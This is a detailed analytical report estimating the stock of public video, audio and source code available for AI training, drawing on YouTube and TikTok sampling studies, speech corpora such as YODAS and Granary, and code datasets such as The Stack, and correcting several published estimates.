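number of videos = 2⁶⁴ × hits / codes tried

*Dialing for Videos* (McGrady, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) used this method to collect a random sample of videos and estimate the size of YouTube. Trying codes one at a time would have taken far too long, so the team took advantage of the search engine ignoring capitalization, along with other shortcuts, to cover about 32,000 codes with each query. *How big is YouTube?* (Zuckerman, 2023) reports that roughly one query in 50,000 found a video, and that the team needed several months to find 10,000.

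According to TechSpot, the researchers tried more than 18 trillion codes and failed about 1.87 billion times for every success. Dividing the 2⁶⁴ possible codes by 1.87 billion gives about 9.9 billion videos. The team collected this sample in 2022, and Zuckerman estimates that people posted over 4 billion more videos in 2023. The total is about 14 billion, close to his published estimate of 13.3 billion for late 2023. By mid-2024 the estimate had risen to between 14.7 and 14.8 billion.

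With 10,000 hits, random error in the count would be only about 2%. The method also works if YouTube assigns codes unevenly, because the researchers drew their guesses from the whole range. It misses private videos, which outsiders can't find.

The team now uses a faster method from 2011, which takes a few hours to produce a new sample. If a code contains a hyphen, YouTube's search engine can find the video from the characters before the hyphen, so a short random string is enough. The results could be biased if videos with hyphens in their codes differ from other videos. *TubeStats and TokStats* (Zheng, Keeney and colleagues, 2026) compared the method's results with the original random sample and found them sufficiently similar.

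### From videos to seconds

The mean length of a YouTube video is 615 seconds and the median is about 60, according to Educating Silicon, a blog that used the sample to estimate how much speech the site contains. The mean is the right figure for calculating the total, because the median doesn't reflect how long the longest videos are and would give a total about ten times too small. A single 12-hour recording lasts as long as 720 videos of median length. The mean is less certain than the number of videos, because it depends on how many very long recordings happen to be in the sample.

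Two other calculations give similar totals.

| Method | Calculation | Total, trillion seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample, 2024 | 14.7 billion videos × 615 seconds | 9.0 |
| Upload rate | 500 hours per minute for ten years | 9.5 |
| Omdia, December 2025 | 280,000 years of video | 8.8 |

The close match in the table is partly luck. The second row assumes that people uploaded video at the same rate for ten years, and it ignores older uploads and deletions. Its rate of 500 hours per minute also fits poorly with the sample for 2023. If people posted 4 billion videos that year at an average of 615 seconds each, they uploaded about 1,300 hours per minute. The two figures are compatible only if the new videos averaged less than four minutes, which is plausible because short videos have become more common.

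The third row comes from Omdia, a market research firm. Advanced Television's *Research* (2026) reports Omdia's estimate of 29 billion videos and 280,000 years of content but doesn't explain how the firm counted them. These figures imply an average length of 305 seconds, half the average in the random sample.

Omdia, or a source it relied on, may have taken its total length from the earlier research and combined it with a newer count of videos. YouTube passed 14.4 billion videos in the first half of 2024, and at 615 seconds each, that many would last 280,000 years. If Omdia's total length were a new measurement, YouTube would have gained about 14 billion videos in 18 months without gaining any footage. Even if the new videos averaged only a minute, they would have added 0.85 trillion seconds, and at an upload rate of 500 hours per minute, the gain would be 1.4 trillion. A reasonable estimate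 for the end of 2025 is therefore about 10 trillion seconds.

The count of 29 billion is harder to check. It implies about 9.5 billion new videos a year, more than twice as many as in 2023. Omdia attributes the growth to AI-generated content, expansion in markets such as India, and YouTube's short-video format, Shorts, which it says makes up over 90% of new uploads. Zheng and colleagues could in principle test the figure with a new sample, but they report that YouTube increasingly blocks automated queries.

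If Omdia is right, the number of videos nearly doubled while the amount of footage grew by perhaps 10 to 15%. A forecast based on the number of videos would therefore greatly overestimate how fast the stock of footage is growing.

### The rest of the internet

Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* estimated that the whole internet holds about 10 trillion seconds of video. It multiplied the number of YouTube videos, about 14 billion, by their average length, and argued that other sites probably don't add much because YouTube accounts for 7% of internet traffic. In the same year, Villalobos and colleagues instead assumed that YouTube also holds 7% of all video, and divided its 9.5 trillion seconds by 0.07 to get 135 trillion. Both estimates come from the same institute, but the second is more than 13 times the first.

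YouTube's 7% share of web traffic doesn't show how much of the world's video it holds. Much of the other 93% goes to search engines, shops and other sites that hold little video, so dividing YouTube's total by 0.07 overestimates the amount of video on the web. YouTube's large share of traffic also doesn't show that it has most of the world's video, because traffic depends on what people watch. Omdia estimates that the most popular 1% of YouTube videos account for 91% of viewing time, so a site can hold a huge amount of video that generates almost no traffic.

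A better test is to count the videos on another large platform. According to the blog Educating Silicon, TikTok's transparency reports show that users posted 163 billion videos between July 2020 and December 2023, and were posting 70 billion a year by the end of that period. The blog extrapolates to about 250 billion videos since TikTok began. At 35 to 40 seconds each, they would total 8.8 to 10 trillion seconds, about as long as everything on YouTube.

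Researchers have also sampled TikTok directly. Each TikTok video has a 64-bit number, and the first half records the second in which the user posted it. Researchers can therefore choose a second and search only the numbers from that second. Some of the remaining bits don't vary, which shortens the search further. The range is still so large that Zheng and colleagues need months to build a random sample.

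Another team used the same structure to collect nearly every post from one hour, and from one minute of each hour of a day. Fast Company Middle East reports that the team estimated 117 million uploads for that day, with an average length of 20.5 seconds. The journal version, *Just Another Hour on TikTok* (2026), gives an estimate of 269 million posts, apparently also for one day. The transparency reports' rate of 70 billion a year is about 190 million a day, which is between the two estimates.

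The sampled length of 20.5 seconds is a bigger problem for the estimate of 10 trillion seconds, because 250 billion videos of that length last only 5.1 trillion seconds. About a fifth of the videos in the TikTok study had disappeared within seven months. If a fifth of all TikTok videos have gone, about 4.1 trillion seconds remain. The footage posted to TikTok by 2024 that is still there therefore probably lasts between 4 and 10 trillion seconds.

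| Public video | Trillion seconds |
|---|---|
| YouTube, end of 2025 | about 10 |
| TikTok, 2024 | 4–10 |
| Instagram Reels, if as large as TikTok | 4–10 |
| Total | 18–30 |

The figure for Instagram is a guess. Educating Silicon suggests that Reels, Instagram's short-video format, may be similar in scale to TikTok, but has no count to support this. Without Instagram, the total is 14 to 20 trillion seconds. The table leaves out Facebook, every other video site, and anything posted to TikTok since 2024. Epoch AI's estimate of 10 trillion seconds is therefore fair for YouTube but too low for the internet, probably by a factor of 1.4 to 3.

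TikTok may also be adding more footage each year than YouTube. Seventy billion videos a year, at 20.5 to 40 seconds each, add 1.4 to 2.8 trillion seconds before deletions. At 500 hours per minute, YouTube adds 0.95 trillion seconds a year.

### Correcting the published token total

Villalobos and colleagues estimate 1,350 trillion text tokens for video, about a third of what their stated rate of 30 tokens per second gives. The error occurs before they scale up from YouTube to the whole internet. They put YouTube's ten years of uploads at 100 trillion tokens, but 9.5 trillion seconds at 30 tokens each is 284 trillion.

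Correcting only the multiplication would make the estimate worse, because 135 trillion seconds is already too high. At 30 tokens per second, a stock of 14 to 30 trillion seconds comes to 420 to 900 trillion tokens. The published total is 1.5 to 3 times too high, because it overstates the number of seconds by more than it understates the tokens per second. On these figures, the raw stock of video is roughly as large as the 510 trillion tokens of text on the indexed web, although the rate of 30 tokens per second is little more than a guess.

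### How much video people could record

The same paper gives an upper bound on how much new video people could make. Manufacturers produced about 7 billion image sensors, the chips that capture light in cameras, in 2020. If every one recorded all year, they would produce about 2×10¹⁷ seconds of footage. The authors describe this as 1,000 times the existing stock, but it is roughly 7,000 to 16,000 times a stock of 14 to 30 trillion seconds.

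This bound shows that cameras aren't the limiting factor, but it is a poor guide to how much footage developers will have. Epoch AI assumes that ordinary video takes up 0.28 megabytes per second. At that rate, a year of such recording would fill about 60 billion terabytes. That is nearly twice the 33 billion terabytes of data of all kinds that the world created, captured or copied in a year, according to a 2018 estimate cited in the same paper. Someone would have to pay to store the footage, most of which would show empty rooms, parked cars and the insides of pockets.

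More realistically, a developer who needs a particular kind of scene can pay people to film it. The cost depends on the people, places and equipment involved, and hardly at all on the camera.

### What the videos contain

McGrady and colleagues also watched about a thousand of the sampled videos and recorded what was in them. Educating Silicon and TechSpot quote some of the results.

| Feature | Share of videos |
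|---|---|
| Some sound | 96.8% |
| Entirely or almost entirely music (of those with sound) | 40.6% |
| Speech in the first minute | 53.9% |
| Signs of editing | 38% |
| A person talking to the camera | 18.3% |
| A professional set or background | 14% |
| A public or semi-public event | 9.1% |

With a sample of a thousand, these percentages are accurate to within about two or three points. More than half of the videos had shaky camerawork.

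Most of these videos get few views. The median video in the mid-2024 sample had 41 views, and 4% had none. Zuckerman found that only about 4% of videos had 10,000 views or more. The videos people watch also differ from the ones they upload. Omdia estimates that professionally filmed videos account for 46% of viewing time, although only 14% of the sampled videos had a professional set or background.

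Videos with few views can still be useful for training. A shaky recording of someone cooking for their family may be as good as a television programme at showing how food, hands and pans move, and it may show a kind of kitchen that rarely appears on television. Zuckerman and McGrady describe YouTube as an "accidental archive" of everyday life for similar reasons. A developer who collects only popular videos gets better camerawork but a narrower range of people and places.

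That range also depends on the platform and the language. Zheng and colleagues report that Hindi videos on YouTube are much newer and shorter than those in English, Spanish or Russian, and that people in Asian countries outside India now use TikTok more than Americans or Europeans do. A collection of long English YouTube videos would miss much of this material.

The percentages in the table are shares of the number of videos, not of hours. Half of all YouTube videos last about a minute or less, so they make up at most about 5% of the total running time. If videos of people talking to the camera tend to be long, they could make up much more than 18% of the running time. Their share can't be calculated from the available percentages without the average length of each kind of video.

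Seconds are an imperfect measure too. A video of a single still picture set to music adds one image to the stock, however long it runs. A day of webcam footage of one street adds more, but far less than thousands of short clips from different places with the same total length. For a developer who wants variety, the number of distinct scenes may matter more than the number of hours, and counting scenes would favour TikTok over YouTube.

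### How much of it developers have collected

Training collections are still small compared with these totals. The 20 million hours of raw footage that NVIDIA collected for its Cosmos models equal about 0.8% of the footage on YouTube in 2024, and the clips it kept for the main stage of training equal less than 0.1%.

The random samples don't add to the supply of training video. Zheng and colleagues save information such as each video's length and number of views, but they discard the audio after identifying the language and don't keep the pictures. They also restrict access to the full list of videos, because many uploaders seem to have expected only friends and family to watch. The samples are still useful for planning a collection, since they show what a developer would find by downloading videos at random.

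### First-person video and robot recordings

Two scarce kinds of footage are especially important for training robots. *First-person video* comes from a camera worn by someone doing a task, so it shows their hands and tools roughly from their point of view. *Robot recordings with actions attached* pair each moment of video with the robot's movements or the commands it received. The table above lists neither kind.

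Researchers could use a random sample to estimate how much first-person video YouTube has, but as with rare kinds of image, the sample would have to be large. Suppose one video in a thousand is first-person and these videos are of average length. YouTube would then have had about 15 million of them in 2024, or 2.5 million hours. A sample of a thousand videos would contain one on average, and often none. To measure the share to within 20%, researchers would need about 100 first-person videos, which would take a sample of about 100,000.

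Researchers could use a program to sort the 100,000 videos instead of watching them all. The team that sampled TikTok trained a program to estimate people's ages and used it to calculate that about one video in five featured children. A similar program could pick out first-person footage, and people could check a few hundred of its decisions to correct the count for mistakes. The count would still include videos of skiing and cycling, which are of little help in training a robot to fold laundry, so researchers would need to count footage of hands at work separately.

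Robot recordings have to be counted differently, because the counts of public video are almost no help. YouTube has many videos of robots, but ordinary videos don't include the commands sent to the motors, which would serve as labels. Researchers can try to infer the movements from the footage, but the result is only an estimate and leaves out forces that the camera can't see.

Estimating the stock of these recordings requires adding up the collections that laboratories and companies have made. The flow depends on how many robots are recording and for how long. A robot that records for eight hours a day, 250 days a year, produces 2,000 hours. At that rate, 10,000 robots would need a year to match the 20 million hours of raw Cosmos footage. If a person has to guide each robot by hand, that would also take 10,000 full-time operators.

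Adding up the collections is hard because some developers may report hours and others *episodes*, which are single attempts at a task. A million episodes would be about 2,800 hours if each lasted ten seconds, but 16,700 hours if each lasted a minute. Large collections may also include smaller ones, so a simple sum could count some recordings twice. A useful inventory would therefore list the hours, the number of tasks and places, the type of robot and the origin of each recording. A thousand hours of one robot arm moving the same blocks would add much less to the stock than a thousand hours in different homes.

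## Counting speech, music and other audio

Estimates of how much public audio exists depend mainly on whether they include the sound in videos. Epoch AI leaves most of it out and estimates 0.5 to 1 trillion seconds. YouTube and TikTok together have 14 to 20 trillion seconds of public video, and about 97% of YouTube videos have sound. Including this sound would make the total 15 to 40 times larger.

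Much of that sound is music or noise. Educating Silicon assumes that 25% of YouTube videos and 18% of TikTok videos have speech worth transcribing. If those videos are of average length, online video adds 3 to 4 trillion seconds of usable speech, still at least three times Epoch AI's figure for all audio.

### Whether soundtracks are redundant

Epoch AI says its figure is low because a video and its sound overlap a great deal, and because much recorded speech, such as audiobooks, already exists as text. It did not measure either effect.

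The first reason is weak for speech, because silent footage of someone talking shows little of what they say. A better reason to leave soundtracks out of a combined total is that Epoch AI based the low end of its token rate for video on speech, so adding the soundtracks could count the same words twice. A developer of speech models doesn't train on the pictures, so they should count the soundtracks in full.

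The second reason holds only if a transcript keeps most of what is useful in a recording. Yadavalli, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *What Do Prosody and Text Convey?*, measured what it loses. They trained one model to judge from the text of a sentence whether the speaker was being sarcastic, and another to judge from the audio. The information that either input X provides about a feature Y is

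I(Y; X) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the feature beforehand and H(Y | X) is the uncertainty that remains once the model has the text or the audio. The audio provided more than ten times as much information as the text about sarcasm, and also about emotion. For whether a sentence was a question, the ratio was only 2.4, since English word order often marks a question anyway.

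These ratios probably overstate the loss, because the models judged each sentence alone and the sarcasm test used 690 lines from television comedies. *Quantifying the redundancy between prosody and text* (Wolf, Pimentel and colleagues, 2023) found much more overlap in English audiobooks. Language models could predict much, but not all, of each word's loudness, length and pitch from the text. This is less surprising for audiobooks, because narrators base their delivery on the text. *The time scale of redundancy between prosody and linguistic context* (Regev, Ohams and colleagues, 2025) found that reliable prediction requires the previous three to eight words, so a full transcript may recover some of the tone that a single sentence lacks.

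None of these experiments measured accent, which standard spelling mostly removes from transcripts. Yadavalli and colleagues treated accent as irrelevant, along with background noise, although a model needs information about accents to understand or imitate speakers from different places.

Transcripts also lose the timing of conversation, because they usually put overlapping remarks one after another. In *DuplexChat*, Nakata, Saito and Saruwatari (2026) measured the overlap in samples of podcast dialogue. Both people spoke at once 10% of the time in English and 21% in Japanese, and about half of all changes of speaker involved some overlap. They separated the two voices with software, so some of the measured overlap may be one voice leaking into the other's track. Even so, a model trained only on transcripts would have little information about when to interrupt or murmur agreement.

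The redundancy argument therefore works for facts and arguments, but much less well for tone, accent and timing.

### Podcasts, songs and broadcasts

Podcasts are the largest source of audio outside online video. Epoch AI estimates that they total 343 billion seconds, based on the 143 million episodes listed in the Podcast Index, a public directory, and an assumed average length of 40 minutes. Educating Silicon considers counts that high less reliable and estimates 240 billion seconds. It assumes 100 million episodes, close to the 94 million that a tracking site reports for Apple's podcast service.

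The episode length of 40 minutes is plausible. Nakata and colleagues extracted an average of 26 minutes of two-person conversation from each of 664,000 English episodes, so the full episodes must have been longer. But their selection favoured long episodes, because they dropped any with fewer than four usable passages of dialogue.

Epoch AI estimates that Spotify's 100 million songs, at about four minutes each, total 24 billion seconds. About 39% of YouTube's videos are entirely or almost entirely music. If they are of average length, they total 3.9 trillion seconds, or 160 times the running time of Spotify's catalogue, but many of them probably use the same recordings. For a developer who wants variety, the number of distinct recordings it can license is a more useful measure.

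Radio produces a lot of speech, but much of it may no longer exist. Educating Silicon assumes that 15% of the world's 44,000 to 66,000 stations broadcast mainly talk, and that each of these produces ten hours of new material a day. At 140 words per minute, this comes to 200 to 300 billion words a year, although the blog reports 160 billion. It guesses that developers could obtain 500 billion words in total from scattered archives. The largest archives it found hold only a few billion.

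Television is an even smaller source. The blog estimates that the 1.1 million titles available to American viewers contain 4 to 5 billion words, and guesses that all accessible archives contain 50 billion.

| Audio outside online video | Calculation | Billion seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Podcasts | 100–143 million episodes × 40 minutes | 240–343 |
| Songs | 100 million × 4 minutes | 24 |
| Radio archives (a guess) | 500 billion words at 140 per minute | 214 |
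| Television archives (a guess) | 50 billion words at 140 per minute | 21 |
| Total | | 499–602 |

The total is near the bottom of Epoch AI's range, and radio makes up more than a third of the total. Without radio, it is 285 to 388 billion seconds. A range of 0.3 to 0.6 trillion seconds therefore fits the evidence better than 0.5 to 1 trillion.

### Private voice messages

People record much more speech in private messages than in podcasts. Epoch AI says WhatsApp users send 7 billion voice notes a year. It estimates that these total 100 billion to 1 trillion seconds of audio, or 1 to 10 trillion seconds over ten years.

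The 7 billion voice notes are probably a daily count. Meta handles more than 140 billion messages a day across WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram, according to a company figure that Educating Silicon quotes. Seven billion voice notes a year would be about 19 million a day, or one message in 7,300. Seven billion a day would be one in 20, which is much more believable.

Epoch AI's conversion implies that a voice note lasts between 14 and 143 seconds. Even at 15 seconds each, 7 billion voice notes a day would come to about 38 trillion seconds of new audio a year, which is more than all the public video on YouTube, TikTok and Instagram. None of this audio is public, and the calculation doesn't show how much of it anyone keeps.

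### Speech as a source of text

A developer short of text can transcribe speech. Educating Silicon estimated how much text this would yield by assuming 140 words per minute and 0.75 words per token, which gives about 3.1 tokens per second of speech.

| Source | Items | Average length | Share with usable speech | Trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | 14.7 billion videos | 615 seconds | 25% | 7 |
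| TikTok | 250 billion videos | 35 seconds | 18% | 4.9 |
| Podcasts | 100 million episodes | 40 minutes | 100% | 0.75 |
| Radio archives | – | – | – | 0.6 |
| Television archives | – | – | – | 0.07 |

The share of usable speech is the weakest assumption in the YouTube estimate. The blog uses 25%, a value between the 18% of sampled videos that show a person talking to the camera and the 54% that have speech in the first minute. A share of 18% would yield about 5 trillion tokens, and 54% would yield about 15 trillion. If talk videos run longer than music videos, the true yield is higher at any of these shares.

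The TikTok estimate is probably too high. It is based on YouTube's 18% figure and a length of 35 seconds per video. Using the sampled average of 20.5 seconds and excluding the fifth of videos that are gone lowers the estimate to 2.3 trillion tokens. The podcast estimate rises to 1.1 trillion tokens using the Podcast Index's count of 143 million episodes.

Epoch AI's estimate for one year of podcasts is 54 billion tokens once its arithmetic is corrected. That figure is based on ten-minute episodes, but Epoch AI assumes 40 minutes elsewhere in the same analysis, which would raise the estimate to 216 billion tokens.

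The sources in the table add up to about 13 trillion tokens, nearly as much as Llama 3's entire training set but less than 3% of the text on the indexed web. If datasets keep growing 2.4-fold a year, adding these tokens would postpone the exhaustion date by about 11 days. Even if developers could use every transcript but only a fifth of web text, the delay would be about seven weeks. Transcripts may still be useful as examples of informal speech or of subjects that people explain aloud more often than in writing.

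### Public speech collections

Researchers have collected only a tiny part of this speech for public use. Chen, Takamichi and colleagues (2026) assembled the largest open collection, YODAS v3, from YouTube videos whose uploaders had chosen a Creative Commons licence. It contains 1.1 million hours (about 4 billion seconds), or 0.04% of the running time of YouTube's public videos.

*Granary* (Koluguri, Sekoyan and colleagues, 2025) combines older collections and replaces their unreliable transcripts. The team started with 1.06 million hours of audio and kept 643,000.

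| Collection | Hours | Languages | Transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| YODAS v3 | 1,100,000 | 147 | mostly automatic |
| Unsupervised People's Speech | 740,000 | 89 | none |
| Granary | 643,000 | 25 | automatic |
| YODAS v2 | 550,000 | 140 | mostly automatic |
| VoxPopuli | 400,000 | 23 | none |
| Emilia | 100,000 | 6 | yes |
| Common Voice | 33,000 | 137 | yes |

Adding up the rows would count some recordings twice, because Granary draws on VoxPopuli and an earlier version of YODAS. Chen and colleagues estimate that there were roughly 2 million hours of open speech before their release. Their release excludes videos already in YODAS v2, so adding it brings the total to about 3 million hours. Some companies have more than 10 million hours for their own models.

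These are mainly speech collections. Chen and colleagues also mention AMUSE, a set of 33,000 hours that mixes speech with music and other sounds.

Speech with human-made transcripts is much scarcer than speech in general. *YODAS* (2024) reported 86,000 hours of speech with captions supplied by uploaders. In YODAS v3, which is twice as large, such captions cover only 3.7% of the data, or about 41,000 hours. Chen and colleagues suggest that YouTube's automatic captions have become good enough that fewer people write their own. If so, the supply of recordings is growing much faster than the supply of human transcripts.

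Automatic transcripts are a partial substitute. Chen and colleagues tested seven languages and found that for six of them, the best speech recognition models came from training that kept low-scoring transcripts. The previous version of YODAS had needed heavy filtering. But a model trained on automatic transcripts can also learn their mistakes, which are likely to be worse in languages with little human-transcribed speech.

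### From English to small languages

Speech data is spread very unevenly across languages. Granary has 275,000 hours of English, 43% of its total, but only 933 hours of Ukrainian.

YODAS v3 appears much more balanced across languages. Chen and colleagues searched YouTube with keywords taken from each language's Wikipedia. They report more than 5,000 hours in each of 73 languages. Arabic and Welsh have the most, with about 25,000 hours each, while English has 17,000, less than 2% of the collection.

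The Welsh figure is hard to believe for a language with fewer than a million speakers. The researchers relied on YouTube's language setting for each video and didn't check the language spoken. When Koluguri and colleagues filtered the earlier YODAS, they discarded about 80% of the Bulgarian and Ukrainian hours, largely because the language labels were wrong. At the same rate, about 5,000 hours of Welsh would remain.

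Most languages have far less. Meta's *Omnilingual ASR* (2025) describes a speech recognition system for more than 1,600 languages, built from public collections, Meta's own data and recordings it paid for. The amount of transcribed speech falls steeply from the best-covered languages to the rest.

| Languages | Transcribed hours per language | Collection |
|---|---|---|
| English | 275,000 | Granary |
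| Ukrainian | 933 | Granary |
| 13 African languages | about 550 | African Next Voices |
| 348 mostly small languages | about 10 | Omnilingual ASR Corpus |

Ten hours of speech at 140 words per minute is 84,000 words, fewer than in one long novel. For many of these languages, it is the first transcribed speech anyone has collected.

Meta also used 3.84 million hours of untranscribed speech in 1,239 languages, plus 460,000 hours whose language it hadn't identified. The transcribed recordings cover more languages, 1,690, but far fewer hours. The paper gives their total as 120,710 hours, but its separate entries add up to 177,700. Depending on which total is used, Meta had 24 to 36 hours of untranscribed speech for every transcribed hour.

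A developer can't close this gap just by downloading more. Meta's contractors aimed to find ten native speakers of each language and record each speaker for an hour, but they couldn't always find enough people. Some speakers weren't comfortable writing their language, so typists prepared the transcripts or someone later typed up handwritten notes. A second contractor checked small samples from 206 languages and found recordings or text with the wrong language label in 20 of them.

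Religious recordings exist in many more languages. *Omnilingual ASR* cites one collection that covers over 4,000 languages, more than half of the roughly 7,000 that have a standard code. But scripture readings rarely include interruptions, slang or everyday subjects, so they are a poor guide to how people talk.

### Conversations with each speaker on a separate channel

Voice assistants that can listen while they talk need training recordings with a separate channel for each speaker, so that the model can learn exactly when one person starts to speak, pauses or interrupts. These recordings are rarer than ordinary podcasts, in which the voices are already mixed together.

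*A Survey of Full-Duplex Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2026) puts the public supply of conversation data at about 5,000 hours. That total includes meetings with several people, a Chinese collection recorded on a single channel, and Easy Turn, a 1,145-hour set for detecting when a speaker's turn ends. The survey gives Easy Turn as an example of two-channel recordings, but its list of collections doesn't include the set's channel format. The other two-speaker, two-channel collections are listed below.

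| Collection | Hours | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher | 2,000 | English telephone calls, 2003–04 |
| CANDOR | 850 | English video calls |
| CallHome | 300 | telephone calls in six languages |
| Switchboard | 260 | English telephone calls |
| HumDial Track 2 | 107 | English and Chinese conversations |

These add up to about 3,500 hours, or about 4,700 with Easy Turn, between 0.1% and 0.2% of all open speech. The largest part, 2,000 hours, comes from one collection of phone calls over twenty years old. New releases can be very small. *Open-Source Full-Duplex Conversational Datasets for Natural and Interactive Speech Synthesis* (2025) offers 15 hours from 14 speakers.

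About 780,000 hours of YODAS v3 have two or more channels that differ, but stereo recordings usually carry the same mixture of voices on both sides rather than a separate channel for each speaker. Recording speakers separately requires two people, separate microphones, exact timing and their consent, and the survey estimates that this costs about ten times as much per hour as recording ordinary speech. Companies that run call centres or voice assistants may have far more of these recordings, but they rarely disclose how much.

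Nakata and colleagues tried to use podcasts to create two-channel recordings, with one voice per channel. Their software finds passages in which exactly two people talk, then uses a model called DialogueSidon to estimate what each voice would have sounded like alone. This produced 283,000 hours of English and 133,000 of Japanese, roughly 90 to 120 times the public supply of real two-channel recordings. *DialogueSidon* (2026), the paper on the model, gives the shortage of real recordings as the reason for developing it.

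In automatic tests, the English tracks were about as well separated as Fisher's, while the Japanese ones were less consistent. Separation is hardest when both people speak at once, which is also when the extra channel is most useful. Nakata and colleagues haven't yet tested whether a dialogue model learns better from this data. They published only the audio addresses and timings, so the collection will shrink as podcasts go offline.

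The team processed only about 2% of the available English feeds. If the rest are similar, the English collection could grow to about 14 million hours. By April 2026 the team had already processed every Japanese feed in the Podcast Index, so there is little Japanese audio left to collect there.

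## Counting the code

Code is easier to count than pictures or sound, because programs are text and most public ones are on a few websites. Estimates of the usable public stock range from under 1 trillion tokens to about 5 trillion, mainly because researchers differ on which files to keep. Even 5 trillion is about 1% of the text on the indexed web. If datasets keep growing 2.4-fold a year, adding that much code would postpone the exhaustion date by four days, or by about three weeks if developers could use only a fifth of the web text.

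### From an archive to a training set

Programmers keep each project in a *repository*, a folder that also records the project's history. Software Heritage, a nonprofit, tries to archive every public repository. Its software lists the projects on sites such as GitHub and GitLab, copies them, and labels each file with an identifier calculated from its contents, so the archive can store identical files only once. Zacchiroli (2026) puts the archive's total at over 27 billion unique files from more than 420 million projects, or about 2 petabytes after compression.

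Converting the archive's 2 petabytes to tokens at about 3.2 bytes each, the rate in the newest large code dataset, would give a meaningless figure of over 600 trillion, because much of the archive is presumably data, images and other large files. The average archived file is about 74 kilobytes even when compressed, while the average in the 32 most popular languages of a training set built from the archive is under 4 kilobytes.

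That training set comes from The Stack v2, a dataset by BigCode, an open research project that Hugging Face and ServiceNow run. According to *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (Lozhkov, Li and colleagues, 2024), BigCode began with the archive as it stood in September 2023 and took only the latest version of each GitHub project's main branch. It dropped very large files, files under copyleft or commercial licences, and projects with identical contents. This left 67.5 terabytes, according to BigCode's documentation, *The Stack v2*.

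The next step was to remove near-copies, such as a file in which someone has changed only a name. The team broke each file into overlapping runs of five words or symbols and compared the sets of runs, A and B, from two files:

similarity = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The similarity of two files is the number of runs they share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. The threshold was 0.7, so two files with 100 distinct runs each counted as near-copies if they shared at least about 82. A method called MinHash estimates this similarity from short summaries of the files, which avoids comparing every possible pair. The team kept one file from each group of near-copies, preferably from a popular project, which halved the dataset to 32.1 terabytes.

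Only a fifth of what remained was in the 32 popular languages. Much of the rest was presumably in data formats. The team then removed files that were mostly numbers or encoded data, files with extremely long lines, and files that a program had generated. These filters cut JavaScript from 1,115 gigabytes to 277, but Java only from 548 to 480.

| Stage of The Stack v2 | Size |
|---|---|
| Selected GitHub files | 67.5 TB |
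| After removing near-copies | 32.1 TB |
| 32 popular languages only | 6.5 TB |
| The same languages in the training set | 1.9 TB |
| Largest training set, 619 languages | 775 billion tokens |
| Smaller training set, 17 programming languages | 525.5 billion tokens |

The smaller set is about two-thirds the size of the larger and leaves out some 600 languages. Both sets went through the same removal of near-copies. Educating Silicon is wrong to describe the smaller set as about half the size and to attribute part of the difference to stricter removal. *Common Corpus* (2025) applied stricter rules to The Stack's two versions, including a requirement for permissive licences, and kept 283 billion tokens.

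The larger total also leaves out some good public code. Lozhkov and colleagues cut Java and JavaScript to 200 gigabytes each after filtering, to stop them from dominating the dataset. That alone removed about 357 gigabytes, or roughly 110 billion tokens.

### Why the newest count is six times larger

Hugging Face has since released a much larger version. Its training set has 15.9 terabytes, or roughly 4.9 trillion tokens, from 173 million repositories, according to *Fresh Data for Coding Models*. The raw collection it was drawn from has 113.7 terabytes from 224 million repositories. According to Hugging Face's documentation, *The Stack v3*, the raw collection includes near-copies and the information developers need to apply their own filters.

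The raw collection is 1.7 times as large as the previous one, but the training set is 6.3 times as large. Most of the training set's growth therefore comes from keeping a greater share of the files rather than from new code. The limits BigCode had placed on common languages, web pages and data formats may explain some of the difference.

The same 15.9 terabytes would be about 6.4 trillion tokens with GPT-2's tokenizer and 4.2 trillion with OpenAI's later one. That difference is small compared with the effect of filtering, so anyone forecasting how much code is left should state their filters first.

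### Why activity grows faster than distinct code

The Software Heritage archive has been growing quickly. The figures below come from *The Software Heritage Graph Dataset* (2020), Software Heritage's *Annual Report* for 2024, and the 2025 report that Software Heritage (2026) summarises.

| Year | Unique files | Projects | Files per project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | over 5 billion | over 80 million | about 63 |
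| 2024 | 22.4 billion | 344 million | 65 |
| 2025 | over 27 billion | 421 million | about 64 |

In 2025 the number of files grew by about 20% and the number of projects by about 23%. Software Heritage's figure of 1.3 new projects per second is roughly the average over its ten years, and the rate in 2025 was about 2.5 per second. By March 2026, Software Heritage (2026) reported 28 billion files.

Unique files have thus kept pace with projects, but distinct code may not have, because the archive counts a file as new if a single character changes. Programmers save their work in *commits*, each of which records the state of the whole project. If a project starts with 1,000 files and a programmer makes 999 further commits, changing one file each time, its history will contain a million appearances of files and 1,999 unique files, though its latest version will have only 1,000 files. *Software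 Provenance Tracking at the Scale of Public Source Code* measured this repetition in the archive and found a "combinatorial explosion" of identical files across commits.

People also copy whole projects to modify them, include other people's libraries in their code, and start from the same tutorials. Near-copies are common among notebooks, which are documents that mix code with explanations and results. Lozhkov and colleagues cut a set of 3.6 million notebooks from Kaggle, a data science site, to 580,000, mainly by removing near-copies.

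GitHub's activity figures have recently grown much faster than the archive. Under30CEO's *Agentic Coding Boom* (2026) reproduces three years of these figures from GitHub's annual report, *Octoverse* (2026). A push uploads one or more commits, and in a pull request a contributor asks a project to accept a change.

| Year | Pushes, billion | Commits, billion | Merged pull requests, million |
|---|---|---|---|
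| 2024 | 5.2 | 10.0 | 402 |
| 2025 | 6.7 | 12.9 | 538 |
| 2026 | 17.9 | 34.3 | 1,300 |

Commits rose by 29% in 2025 and 166% in 2026, when AI agents were opening a growing share of pull requests. The raw size of The Stack grew by 68% between its last two versions, which is 19 to 30% a year if the snapshots are two to three years apart. Forecasters therefore shouldn't use the growth in commits as the growth rate of training data. These figures don't prove that distinct code grew more slowly than commits in 2026, because the archive's latest count predates the summer, when activity rose most.

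The commit counts are also hard to compare. The 2025 edition of GitHub's *Octoverse* reported nearly 1 billion commits for 2025, a thirteenth of the figure in the table. GitHub's *What 986 million code pushes say about the developer workflow in 2025* uses "pushes" and "commits" for the same number. Pull requests are more consistent, since the 2025 edition's average of 43.2 million a month comes to 518 million a year.

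Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code* (2026) reports 1.4 billion commits in April 2026, 2.9 billion in August and 7.4 billion in September. If the monthly number never fell during the year, the yearly total could be at most 28.8 billion, not 34.3 billion. Either there was an earlier peak or the monthly and yearly figures count different things.

### All the code ever written

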